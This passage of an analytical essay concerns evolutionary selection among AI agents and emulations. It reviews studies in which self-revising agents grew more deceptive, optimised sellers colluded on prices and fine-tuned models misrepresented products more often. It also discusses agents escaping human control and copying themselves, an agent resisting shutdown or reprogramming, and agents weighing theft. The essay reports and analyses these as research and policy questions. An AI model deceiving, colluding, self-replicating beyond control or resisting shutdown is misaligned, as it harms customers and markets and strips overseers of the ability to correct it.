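The results depended on the model. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous in three of the five runs. Those on GPT-4o became less cooperative in all five, though the change was tiny in absolute terms, and several groups on Gemini 1.5 Flash improved for a while and then collapsed. Initial generosity seemed to matter too. The three Claude groups that became more generous gave away between 50% and 54% on average in the first generation, while the other two gave away 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one.

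In another version of the experiment, donors could punish a partner by spending units to destroy twice as many of the partner's. Claude groups got richer with this option, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer.

Selection alone can't explain these trends. The agents knew that the best half would survive, and newcomers could read the winners' advice. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models' own tendencies when writing strategies may therefore have caused part of the change, but the experiment had no neutral condition to measure this. All three models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

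*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) examined which strategies would survive if agents could read one another's code. Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, wrote short Python programs to play for it and revised them after seeing the opponent's last program. Some agents were told only to maximise their own payoff, others were told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group was allowed to deceive whenever it helped.

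The agents played two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate earn 3 points each and two who defect earn 1 each, but if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. In the Coin Game, players collect coloured coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate how a mixed population would change:

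rate of change of x_i = x_i · (f_i − f̄)

where x_i is the share of the population that belongs to type i, f_i is that type's average payoff against the current mix, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A type grows if it earns more than average. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over, and the cooperative and deceptive types disappeared. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle into being either entirely cooperative or entirely deceptive.

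An invented example shows how both outcomes can be stable. Suppose cooperative programs earn 3 points against each other and 1 against deceptive programs, while deceptive programs earn 2 against cooperative ones and 1.5 against each other. Cooperative programs earn more and take over if they make up more than a third of the population, and die out if they make up less. A developer who released enough cooperative programs at the start could therefore have a lasting effect on the outcome, at least until somebody invented a better strategy.

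No agent multiplied or disappeared in this study, and its calculation assumes that each type never changes its instructions and always earns the same against a given opponent. Each player could also read the short Python program that determined all of its opponent's moves. Real agents run on neural networks, so the experiment doesn't answer Assadi's doubt that agents could prove their intentions by sharing code.

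### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Deceptive agents gained little over their opponents in those games, perhaps because the opponents could read their programs and adapt. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a market where the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders told it. Pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a clothing brand needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in 10 days but needs at least $6,500. A second copy of GPT-4o compared the bidders' claims with their private profiles and counted the false ones.

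After a session, one bidder reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. Across six models with no explicit permission to deceive, the share of turns containing a false claim then rose from 48% to 63% on average, and the share of contracts won rose from 6% to 37%. Ying and colleagues conclude that agents that revise themselves under competition tend to become more deceptive, because a deceptive strategy works for many kinds of contract. In another test, Gemini and Qwen agents that had been encouraged to deceive learned a strategy in one scenario and won every contract in nine others, while a Qwen agent told to be honest won 67%.

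These results are weaker than they look. Each agent rewrote its instructions only once, and the share of sessions containing a false claim was already 84% to 94% before the rewrite and rose to 90% to 98% afterwards. Even with the honest instructions, the Gemini and Kimi agents made false claims in about 40% of their turns. The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that a rare alternative can't displace from a population. Testing that claim would require a population in which different strategies spread or die out.

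The jump in contracts won is also hard to interpret. The figures from before the rewriting are identical to those for a single written pitch, where the two bidders together won at most 12% of contracts. When bidders debated over several turns, one of them always won, even without any rewriting. The single-pitch figures also appear inconsistent. If a bidder speaks only once, the share of sessions with a false claim should equal the share of turns with one, but the paper gives 88% and 52% for Qwen.

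Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, used a separate model to rewrite an instruction shared by two competing sellers. The sellers were agents running on GPT-5.2, and they sold competing products in simulated markets that lasted 30 periods. Each could see the other's prices but not its costs, sales or profits, and they couldn't talk. After they had traded in four markets, this separate model read the records and improved the instruction. It did this three times, and Tian barred it from mentioning particular prices or passing secret signals.

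The sellers were already charging more than the competitive price before their instructions were rewritten. The new instructions didn't raise their combined profit significantly, but they made prices steadier and brought each seller's profit closer to what it would be if a monopolist set both prices. The final instructions were to keep a steady position relative to the rival's price without matching it exactly, and to stop experimenting after a couple of weak results. An earlier version also included an instruction to follow when the rival's prices drifted upwards. The steadier pricing carried over to four new markets.

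This is only modest evidence of learned collusion. The improvement in coordination had a p-value of 0.03 and was one of several comparisons. More importantly, the same optimiser was used for both of Tian's sellers and was designed to raise their joint profits. An optimiser used for only one seller might have led it to undercut the other. Competitors can end up sharing an optimiser in a similar way if they buy the same pricing software. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued the software company RealPage, alleging that its product helped competing landlords keep rents high.

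### Training models on what wins

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. Instructed to stay truthful, a model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the version they preferred, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the winner. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience would think of each version.

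The trained models won more often. With the second method, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained version's 55.9% of the time, and real people preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60% (from about 23 to 27 of 1,024). False information in Qwen's social media posts had the largest relative increase, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts (from about 17 to 49).

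El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content in the output of each of two models and found an increase in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, Llama's social media posts became more popular, but the share with false information fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. They then repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and education instead of a biography. The models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased. But false information in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

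Winning may not explain all of the increase. With the simpler method, Qwen's sales pitches gained only 0.08 percentage points against the untrained version, but the share with misrepresentations rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. If the extra false claims won over hardly any customers, the training may have made Qwen write more like a salesman whether or not that helped. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would test this, as the neutral condition tested for a bias in rewriting prompts.

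### Simulated businesses

In experiments where AI agents run whole businesses, prices have ended up too high in some cases and too low in others. A review of such simulations, *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), describes firms run by GPT-4 that drifted above the competitive price without communicating and came close to a cartel once they could talk. According to *Agent Bazaar* (2026), leading models also formed what amounted to price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, where they run competing vending businesses. But in *Agent Bazaar*'s own markets, sellers undercut each other until they were selling below cost.

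*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both post offers. Markets of human traders usually settle close to the price at which supply equals demand, but markets of AI agents did so less well. Sellers can form a cartel and overcharge customers, or they can undercut each other below cost and risk bankruptcy. Which happens may depend on how many sellers there are, whether they can talk and what instructions they have, so a result from one simulated market may not hold in another.

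Some simulations penalize failure. In *Market-Bench* (2026), firms compete in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, and go bankrupt when their funds fall below zero. But most of the work is very small in scale. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that economic studies often have only two agents interacting under fixed rules.

### Wealth, copying costs and time

No agent in these experiments owns wealth the way the independent digital funds in earlier examples do. The agents in the arithmetic market had balances, but they couldn't invest or lend the money, or choose what to spend it on. High profits only gave an agent's prompt a better chance of being copied.

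The agents didn't pay for the copies either. The experimenters gave every replacement 1,000 new units to start with. In the token market, with about two replacements a round, these grants totalled nearly 50,000 units over 25 rounds, about as much as all the agents earned from their answers. Even at the end, the average agent used 160 tokens on an answer that paid 100. If agents had needed to fund copies from their own profits, only those that used fewer than 100 tokens per answer could have multiplied, and a population with none would have died out. The experiment therefore favoured agents that lost money slowly, whereas real investors would eventually stop funding them.

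None of these experiments has made agents compete for years. The agents in the arithmetic market had no memory, and *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* points out that the language models in such simulations don't acquire lasting skills, strategies or tools. A longer competition would also give customers time to find out what they had bought. The clothing brand would know after two weeks that its shop wasn't ready, and could hire somebody else next time or warn other clients. This might favour honest bidders, or those whose false claims customers never discover.

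## Whether anything humans value would survive the competition

In the arithmetic market, selection eliminated accuracy because it rewarded only brevity. Bostrom worries that competition among digital minds could eventually eliminate art, friendship and even consciousness in the same way. He made this argument in his 2004 paper on human evolution and again in chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

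### Bostrom's argument

People devote much of their lives to things they value for their own sake, such as jokes, love, games, art and sport. Bostrom calls agents that do this eudaemonic, from the Greek word for flourishing. He contrasts them with agents that care only about fitness and put everything they have into surviving and multiplying.

Evolution produced eudaemonic agents, which suggests that their pursuits once helped them survive or reproduce. One explanation is that a witty remark or a difficult dance shows allies and possible mates that the performer is clever and healthy, because such performances are hard to fake. Bostrom argues that digital minds could prove their quality with fewer resources. An employer might test a copy of the mind on a trial task or rely on a trusted auditor. The pursuits would then use up resources without giving any competitive advantage, and agents without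 them would grow faster.

Some kinds of display might still give a competitive advantage, but they would not necessarily be worth having. One of Bostrom's examples is the potlatch, a ceremony at which chiefs on the Pacific coast of North America gave away or destroyed valuable property to show their wealth.

The argument that consciousness could disappear also depends on digital minds replacing their own faculties with rented programs. Two human brains can't exchange parts, because each encodes what it knows in its own way, but digital minds built to a common standard could. An upload that is bad at accounts might rent an arithmetic program, then another to put its thoughts into words, and finally one to examine its goals and manage its affairs. Uploads that did all this themselves would fall behind. If none of the rented programs were conscious and they worked together without a conscious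 mind in charge, the result could be what Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children", a highly productive economy with nobody there to benefit.

Whether competition would eliminate consciousness depends on what consciousness is. According to global workspace theory, it arises when a mind makes information available to many of its parts at once. If that is right, firms that needed this kind of coordination would recreate consciousness, perhaps in something very unlike a person. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness, even while it simulates a brain. In that case, there would be no conscious emulations for competition to eliminate.

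### The ascended economy

In his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander describes how ordinary business decisions could produce a similar result. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers want to support their families, and its chief executive wants a very big yacht. At the end of the supply chain, a mother wants a car to take her child to football practice.

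Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm that searches for better designs, and its chief executive with software that runs businesses. Each change raises profits. He then supposes that the company has no human shareholders, only banks that lend to increase their own value, and that its batteries no longer go into people's cars but into trucks that carry raw materials to other companies. If this happens everywhere, banks run by algorithms lend to companies run by algorithms, which supply other such companies, and no human takes part. Alexander calls this the ascended economy and credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Land. It could open mines, build railways and conquer other planets, but Alexander considers it utterly pointless.

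Such an economy is at least mathematically possible. In 1937, the mathematician John von Neumann published a model of an economy in which goods serve only to make more goods. Workers enter the model only through the food and other necessities they consume, which count as inputs to production. The model has prices, an interest rate and a steady rate of growth, and it works equally well if the workers are robots that need only electricity.

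It is less clear how the humans would disappear. Shareholders gain when a company replaces its workers and managers, but they don't gain by giving up their shares. They would have to lose their shares in some other way, or leave them to a trust that reinvests everything. Alexander also argues that most consumers are already companies, governments and organisations. Companies buy a great deal from one another, but most of it goes into things that people eventually use, and household spending makes up about two-thirds of American GDP. As long as people own much of the capital and spend the income from it, machines will go on making what people want. The last humans would therefore leave the economy only after losing their wealth, though companies that paid no dividends could gradually outgrow those that did.

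Alexander reads Land as believing that this future wouldn't be a dystopia, that the economy would acquire a kind of agency, and that economic growth would become the destiny of civilisation. Alexander thinks Land confuses a maximally efficient economy with God, but warns that he may be misinterpreting Land. Somebody who valued intelligence or productive power for its own sake could consistently welcome an ascended economy. Its growth figures wouldn't give anyone else a reason to welcome it, because efficiency normally means getting more of what somebody wants from the same resources, and this economy might contain nobody who wanted anything.

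### Editing emulations into pure workers

Alexander regards Hanson's em economy as an early stage of the same process. He imagines a spectrum from the present world, through emulations with leisure and then emulations without it, to the ascended economy. Engineers could move emulations along this spectrum by editing them.

Hanson expects that emulations may suppress their sexual desires in order to work better, perhaps with a switch that they control. Alexander thinks this would happen almost as soon as the em era began. He worries more about other edits, such as a simulated stimulant that keeps a worker's mind from drifting. Emulations have no bodies for the drug to harm, and an employer could reload a backup if the drug damaged the mind. Engineers could quickly improve such edits by testing them on thousands of copies of the same person.

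The other edit gives somebody control of an emulation's reward centre, the part of the brain that produces pleasure. An emulation that controlled its own reward centre could feel pleasure at will and would hardly need leisure. If its employer had control, the emulation might never want to think about anything except its current task. Alexander thinks this condition would be more abject than slavery, though Hanson argues that emulations would rarely be slaves.

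He sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such workers and an ascended economy, and isn't even sure what it would mean for the workers to be conscious. This goes too far, because a worker who thinks only about invoices can still be happy or miserable. Two economies could produce the same goods while one contained a trillion suffering minds and the other none.

### Hanson's reply

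In a blog post, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander underestimates how useful human habits are. Breaks make workers more productive, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind finds problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and play office politics, and love and sex help to form and maintain relationships. All these traits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete. Hanson thinks it would make little sense to throw most of them out and start again, so he expects an em economy to repair and repurpose them.

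Breaks show how a habit can remain useful and still almost vanish from people's lives. In his book, Hanson estimates that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores it by 1% a minute. An hour of work therefore lowers performance by 6%, and a six-minute break restores it. But an employer of emulations can get the benefit of rest while providing very little of it. In an example from Slate Star Codex, one emulation takes a holiday every day. Each morning, its employer makes a thousand copies, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and works cheerfully, but only about one in a thousand of the days these minds live through is a holiday.

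A reader of Hanson's reply raised another difficulty. Suppose researchers produce an edited emulation that does the same work with 10% less computing power, and charge it 5% of its wages as a licence fee. If an ordinary emulation costs $100 a day to run, the edited one costs $90. It can cover its costs and the fee at any wage above $94.74, so it can undercut the original and its copies can take over the industry. The researchers could then collect 5% of the industry's wages until somebody made a better edit, so they have a strong reason to look for such edits. They would only need to remove something that uses computing power and adds nothing to the work.

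Hanson's best defence against this objection is his assumption that engineers won't understand the brains they copy. If affection, curiosity and persistence depend on the same circuits, an engineer who removes affection may get a worse worker. But this protects traits like affection only while engineers lack that understanding, and competition rewards them for learning more.

It protects AI agents much less, because their developers don't have to start from a human brain. Alexander points out that engineers built cars without imitating muscles, and that the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Alexander predicts that emulations would also become cogs, and would "no more fall in love than an automobile would eat hay and whinny".

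A designed mind could serve the function of a human trait without the accompanying experience. A developer could get the benefit of a wandering mind by having a second program look for unexpected problems while the first one works. Love keeps partners loyal when they might gain by leaving, but two programs with the same owner may not need it. Hanson's argument gives good reason to think that many of these functions would survive, but much less reason to think that the feelings would. Agents may need to seem sociable as long as some of their customers are people, but they could do so without enjoying company.

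### Whether a life of work is worth living

Hanson also defends the value of work. He thinks Alexander finds value only in leisure, sex and thoughts that drift away from the job. He finds this ironic because Alexander writes long, careful essays on top of a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist. Hanson thinks there would be demand for many copies of Alexander in an em economy, largely unchanged. He adds that most of the people we admire tend to be workaholics, so we can hardly deny the value of emulations equally devoted to their work.

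This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only leisure matters, since a surgeon absorbed in an operation isn't wasting her life. But she presumably chose surgery, can stop if she comes to hate it, and has patients who recover. A worker whose employer controls her rewards has neither of those freedoms. And in an ascended economy, companies only supply other companies, so her work doesn't help anyone the way surgery helps patients.

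Alexander concedes that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where everyone is happy to work eighteen hours a day because selection favoured people like that. He would defend his own values anyway, even if they are provincial and arbitrary. In his book, Hanson advises readers who dislike the em era to first consider it from the point of view of its typical residents, including what they enjoy and what makes them proud. This would help readers find out whether the residents are happy. But the residents' approval would be weak evidence that the change was an improvement, because employers would copy only the people who liked the new arrangement.

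Hanson and Alexander are also talking about different periods. Hanson writes that he is "not trying to offer any long term assurances" and that it is reasonable to worry about what we will lose. He doubts that thoughtless workers would be the most productive in the early em era. Alexander worries about where the process ends. Emulations could begin much as Hanson describes and later become what Alexander fears.

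### Consciousness, enjoyment, culture and control

Disputes about whether human values would survive often conflate the survival of conscious minds, their happiness, human culture, and human control. Conscious minds could survive in an economy without being happy, or they could be happy while most of human culture was lost. Humans could lose control in either case.

| Outcome | Conscious minds | Enjoyment | Human culture | Human control |
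|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulations as Hanson expects them | Yes, if emulations can be conscious | Mostly | Changed but recognisable | Little |
| Emulations whose employers control their rewards | Yes, if emulations can be conscious | As much as employers allow | Little beyond what work requires | Little |
| Unconscious AI agents trained on human writing, with no humans left | No | No | Language, knowledge and habits | No |
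| Humans who remain in charge of unconscious machines | Yes | Depends on how people live | Yes | Yes |

Human culture could outlast everyone who cares about it. Agents trained on human writing might keep using English, contract law and double-entry bookkeeping long after the last person had died. Keeping humans in control wouldn't guarantee a good outcome either, since people could choose to create digital workers that suffer.

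### Competing now and spending later

The musical agents in the earlier example started as half the population and dwindled because they spent resources on music in every round. If they had put off composing until the competition was over, they would have multiplied as fast as everyone else and could then have spent half the world's resources on music. An agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to compete first in this way, because winning resources now lets it do more toward its goal later.

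Carl Shulman, who later wrote about digital minds with Bostrom, made this argument in 2012 with an example about colonising space. One civilisation, the Eudaimonians, wants to fill the universe with people leading rich and happy lives, while another, the Locusts, wants only to spread. Both send out probes that build copies of themselves at each star they reach. A probe has to carry so much technical knowledge that an instruction to create happy lives at the end might add only a billionth to what it stores. Shulman suggests this might slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which would matter far less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

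His figures are illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact size. If keeping a dormant goal reduces agents' growth by a billionth per round, their share takes about 4.6 billion rounds to fall from half to 1%. At one round a day, that is more than 12 million years.

In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) makes a related argument, that natural selection favours patience. He concludes that the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then. People who care mainly about themselves have less reason to save for so distant a date. Christiano's median expectation is that the future will be much more altruistic than the present, and he rejects the idea that we are falling towards a "Darwinian attractor of cutthroat competition".

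But patient people aren't necessarily kind. Someone who wants the distant future to contain nothing but monuments to himself can wait as long as someone who wants it to be full of happy people. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of Christiano's post, points out that his argument also implicitly assumes that each generation creates the next and guides it by its own values. This assumption fails in the ecosystem scenario, where agents spread without anyone choosing among them. It is also doubtful where firms select agents for profit, because the resulting traits may not be ones that anybody wanted.

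### What waiting requires

The dormant goal has to survive until the agents can act on it. While they wait, agents that want to compose later behave just like agents that only want to grow, so selection neither removes the goal nor preserves it. If a few copies lose it by accident in each round, nothing restores it. The table shows what share of a population would keep the goal if losing it brought no advantage and nobody ever regained it.

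| Copies that lose the goal in each round | Share that keep it after 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Shulman expects very little loss, because computers can compare several copies of a file and correct any errors. This is convincing for agents that stay the same, but agents that have to keep up with rivals can't just copy themselves. They have to build better successors, perhaps with a completely different design, and give each one the old goal. If they do this by training, the successor may learn only an approximation of the goal. Its makers would also find the mistake hard to detect, because the goal isn't supposed to affect what the successor does until the competition ends.

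The competition must also end, or ease enough for agents to stop putting everything into it. Shulman gives a physical reason why a race through space would end. The universe is expanding, so most galaxies are already too far to reach. Once probes have claimed the last reachable ones, using up resources to travel faster gains nothing. Hanson agreed that civilisations could compete hard first and use their resources later, but thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Agents that stopped too early would lose ground, just as the musical agents did.

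Competition in an economy on Earth has no equally clear end point. Growth would eventually reach physical limits, but the winners could still fight over what they had. An owner who turned her factories into concert halls might lose them to a neighbour who had built weapons. Shulman thinks the distances between stars would make attacks difficult, but digital rivals on Earth could reach one another's computers in a fraction of a second. If defence permanently took half of every owner's resources, their deferred spending would achieve half of what they had hoped, and if it took everything, they could never spend anything on what they valued.

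Even if agents succeed in postponing what they value until the competition ends, those who live during it gain nothing. This matters less for Shulman's probes, which would consist mostly of engines, fuel and machinery, with little computing power for minds. Hanson's cities would contain trillions of minds, all living while anyone who stopped competing would fall behind. Biological people can't defer their needs either. They would benefit from the agents' later spending only if the agents wanted humans to exist and some humans were still alive.

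### Whose good counts

Someone who regards AI agents as humanity's descendants may not think their success is a loss at all. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this disagreement into a single number. They begin with work by AI agents that looks productive but doesn't serve human intentions, such as teaching software that pleases students by giving them the answers. They measure it as

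X_A = (1 − τ) · (1 − s_v) · L_a

where L_a is the amount of work that agents do, s_v is the share of it that people can afford to check, and τ is how well the agents' aims match human intentions, from 0 to 1. If agents do 1,000 units of work, people can check 60% of it and τ is 0.9, then X_A is 40. In their model, these 40 units use up resources that people could have consumed or invested. Total welfare is

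W = ∫ e^(−rt) · [U(C_Y) + λ · V(X_A)] dt

where C_Y is human consumption, U is the benefit people get from it, V is the benefit that X_A has for an AI civilisation, and r is the rate at which later benefits count for less. The integral adds up the benefits over all future time. Catalini and his co-authors call λ the identity parameter. When λ is 0, AI is only a tool and everything in X_A is waste. They call this the parasite view. When λ is 1, AI agents are our evolutionary descendants and the same resources are their inheritance. On this successor view, even the collapse of human consumption is acceptable if the agents benefit enough.

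An invented example shows how much depends on this number. Suppose people can keep control and enjoy a benefit of 100 a year, or lose control and enjoy 20 while AI agents enjoy 500. Losing control is better whenever

20 + λ · 500 > 100, which means λ > 0.16.

Somebody who cared about an AI agent's benefit only a fifth as much as a human's would therefore have to prefer human disempowerment.

But λ reflects how much we care, which doesn't determine whether anyone is there to benefit. If the agents aren't conscious and nothing can be good or bad for them, V is zero and λ makes no difference. X_A is also an odd measure of what descendants would enjoy, because it counts only work that departs from what people wanted. A conscious agent that did exactly as its owner asked would add nothing to X_A, however happy or miserable it was.

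The discount rate also matters for deferred spending. At 3% a year, a benefit a hundred years away counts for 5% of its value, and one a thousand years away for less than a trillionth. At that rate, a paradise that followed a thousand years of competition would be worth almost nothing today. Shulman's and Christiano's arguments therefore appeal mainly to people who think distant lives matter about as much as present ones.

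Catalini and colleagues suggest that people might avoid the choice by enhancing their own minds. Enhanced people could keep checking what the agents did, and people and agents might come to agree about the world, since there is only one reality to discover. But Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement doesn't guarantee shared aims. The main difficulty is that people and agents could agree about the facts and still have conflicting aims.

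### What an efficient market would prove

Economists often defend markets with the first welfare theorem, which holds that a competitive market is Pareto efficient under certain conditions. This means that nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that the theorem means little until we decide who counts. He sorts AI systems into four groups. Tools have no welfare, and delegates act for someone else whose welfare counts. Agents, in his terms, count because they make their own economic decisions, and welfare subjects count because they can, for example, suffer. A system can therefore be very powerful in the market and still not count. Perrier doesn't claim that any present AI is conscious.

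He then shows that the usual proof still works once the list is fixed, provided that several other conditions hold. Suppose a different arrangement made one party on the list better off and none worse off. The better-off party's new bundle of goods must cost more than its current one, or the party would already have chosen it. The others' new bundles must cost at least as much as their current ones. The new arrangement would then cost more than anything the economy could supply at current prices, so it isn't possible.

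An arrangement can be efficient under one list of who counts and inefficient under another. Suppose a person uses 60 units of electricity and a program uses 40 to compose music that nobody hears. If only people count and the person could use more electricity, giving her all 100 units would be an improvement, so the present division is inefficient. If the program also counts and enjoys composing, taking its electricity would make it worse off, so the division is efficient. The theorem also does not guarantee fairness. An economy in which humans had 1% of everything could be efficient even if every human counted.

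Perrier's definition requires at least one human in the economy. Without that requirement, an ascended economy containing nobody whose welfare counted would automatically qualify as efficient, because no change could make anybody better off. A planet of abandoned factories would qualify for the same reason. This is a problem for anyone who, like Land in Alexander's account, treats maximum efficiency as a goal in itself.

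One of Perrier's conditions, which bears directly on edited emulations, is that nobody may manipulate the beliefs or preferences of those who count unless those people are compensated or an institution governs the manipulation. He argues that satisfying a desire somebody else induced isn't the same as satisfying one a person formed for herself. If employers could make their workers want nothing but work, without compensating them or being governed by any institution, the theorem would not show that the result was efficient, even if every worker reported being delighted.

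## What could hold selection back, and at what cost

A rule against editing workers until they want nothing but work would cost employers money. An employer who broke it would grow faster than one who kept it, so someone would have to enforce it. Every other way of holding selection back has the same enforcement problem. Some proposals would limit who may copy an agent, what agents can own, or how fast a fortune can grow, and the most ambitious would end the competition.

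### Controlling who may copy an agent

Müller and colleagues propose complete human control over AI reproduction, which would have to be centralised, according to the press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They also propose that regulators treat modified versions of a model as genetic material, and they want to change which traits are selected for so that deceptive agents leave fewer copies.

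To put this into practice, Rana and Singh suggest that developers of powerful agents keep lineage records of the prompts, memories, tools and merged models that went into each version. Every version would carry a revocable digital signature, and no agent could rent computers or deploy itself without supervision. If one version turned out to cheat, investigators could look up its descendants and cloud companies could refuse to run them.

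Müller and his co-authors insist on complete control because partial control selects for agents that escape it. Suppose a million escaped agents double in number every month, and each month defenders then find and delete 99% of them, but one of the original million is invisible to the defenders. After three months, about eight ordinary agents and eight invisible ones are left. After 20 months there are about a million agents again, and the defenders can't find any of them.

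Complete control may be out of reach. Nobody can recall a model whose parameters thousands of people have downloaded, and someone who owns the hardware can ignore signatures. Müller and colleagues themselves cite a 2026 experiment in which language models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. A single country that refused to join could supply everyone else.

Even if control worked, whoever could revoke signatures would decide which agents exist, and therefore which firms stay in business, and inspectors would have to know what runs on every large computer. Müller and colleagues defend strict measures with the precautionary principle, and argue that society should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. But the version they quote, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, recommends only cost-effective measures. A central office that controlled all AI reproduction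 could also do catastrophic harm, so worst-case reasoning counts against creating one. Lineage records and revocable signatures would be much less burdensome. They wouldn't stop selection, but they would let people see which traits were spreading.

Beren Millidge would instead ban AI agents from acting independently. They could still do short, limited tasks, but humans would keep a "monopoly on coherent, long-term, directed agency". He suggests laws that require a human in the loop, or at least require systems to be ones that people can audit and control.

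Such a ban would be hard to define, because a series of agents that each run for one day and leave notes for the next could carry out a plan for years. Rana and Singh's test might catch this, since it checks whether memories persist from one instance to the next.

When a human must approve an agent's work, a faster agent spends a larger share of its time waiting. Suppose a person takes ten minutes to approve each hour's worth of work. An agent at 1,000 times human speed finishes that work in 3.6 seconds and then waits for a subjective week, so it works less than 1% of the time. An agent at eight or nine times human speed, roughly what researchers measured in 2025, works for about seven minutes and waits for ten. Requiring approval is tolerable now, but the temptation to drop the requirement will grow as agents get faster.

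### Giving agents rights, or giving their companies human owners

While Millidge wants to stop agents from supporting themselves, *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting them earn and keep money. Salib and Goldstein start with an AI company that owns an agent with the wrong goals. An agent whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the company will want to switch it off or reprogram it. The agent then has a reason to resist, which creates the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein want to escape.

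Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment would add little, because the agent already expects to be switched off. A right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, because humans couldn't credibly promise to honour it as agents became more capable, and it would benefit the agent only at the owner's expense. The two sides couldn't just sign a peace treaty, because there might be nobody left to sue after a breach. Ordinary trades avoid these problems, because both sides gain from each trade and a court can enforce it.

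Trade could change the incentive to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack gives the attacker 5 and the victim 0, and mutual attack leaves each with 1. Attacking is the best choice whatever the other side does. If trade makes peace worth more than 5, a side that expects the other to keep the peace does better by keeping it too. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

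Trade can only have this effect while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that even if agents could do every job better than people, they might leave some jobs to people and spend their own time on more valuable work. But an agent won't pay a person more than it would cost to run another copy of itself. Speed is also an obstacle, because an agent that runs at 1,000 times human speed experiences one calendar year as 1,000 years. If it values each subjective year at 95% of the one before, a delivery due in one calendar year is practically worthless to it.

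Owning property could restrain agents in another way, by giving them something to lose. Suppose an agent with wealth W can steal an amount G, and a court that catches it takes everything. If the chance of being caught is c, stealing raises the agent's expected wealth when

(1 − c) · (W + G) > W.

If an agent can steal $10,000 with a 10% chance of being caught and losing everything it owns, it gains on average by stealing only if it owns less than $90,000.

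These rights would speed up leakage, because the thrifty digital funds in the earlier examples could begin to catch up with human owners only if they could keep what they earned. The rights also do nothing to slow selection, because agents that save and copy themselves fastest could pay for their own growth. The case for rights therefore depends on whether violent conflict is a greater danger than gradual dilution. It is strongest if agents with their own aims will exist regardless of the law, and weak if developers can avoid making them.

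*How to Count AIs*, which Salib and Goldstein wrote with Yonathan Arbel, proposes a compromise called the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court, and its owners would have to disclose their names. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Banks and customers would accept only actions that carried the A-corp's signature, so anyone harmed by an agent could trace the company and its owners.

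The profits would legally belong to humans, which should limit leakage. But an AI that held the main key could spend the company's money as it liked, so people could lose control of wealth they still owned. The owners would also have limited liability, so they could normally lose only what they had invested. In the theft example, an owner could assign risky work to an A-corp that held only $20,000, and that A-corp would gain by stealing. Existing law sometimes makes owners pay a company's debts, and Arbel and his co-authors would extend owners' liability if experience showed a need. Requiring each A-corp to hold enough capital or insurance would also help.

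The proposal itself relies on selection. Arbel and his co-authors expect badly organised A-corps to waste their money and computing power until they fail, leaving those whose agents work together towards stable goals. The survivors would respond predictably to fines, as courts need them to. They would also be the best at holding on to resources, and selection would not make their goals good for people.

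### Taxing the fortunes that grow fastest

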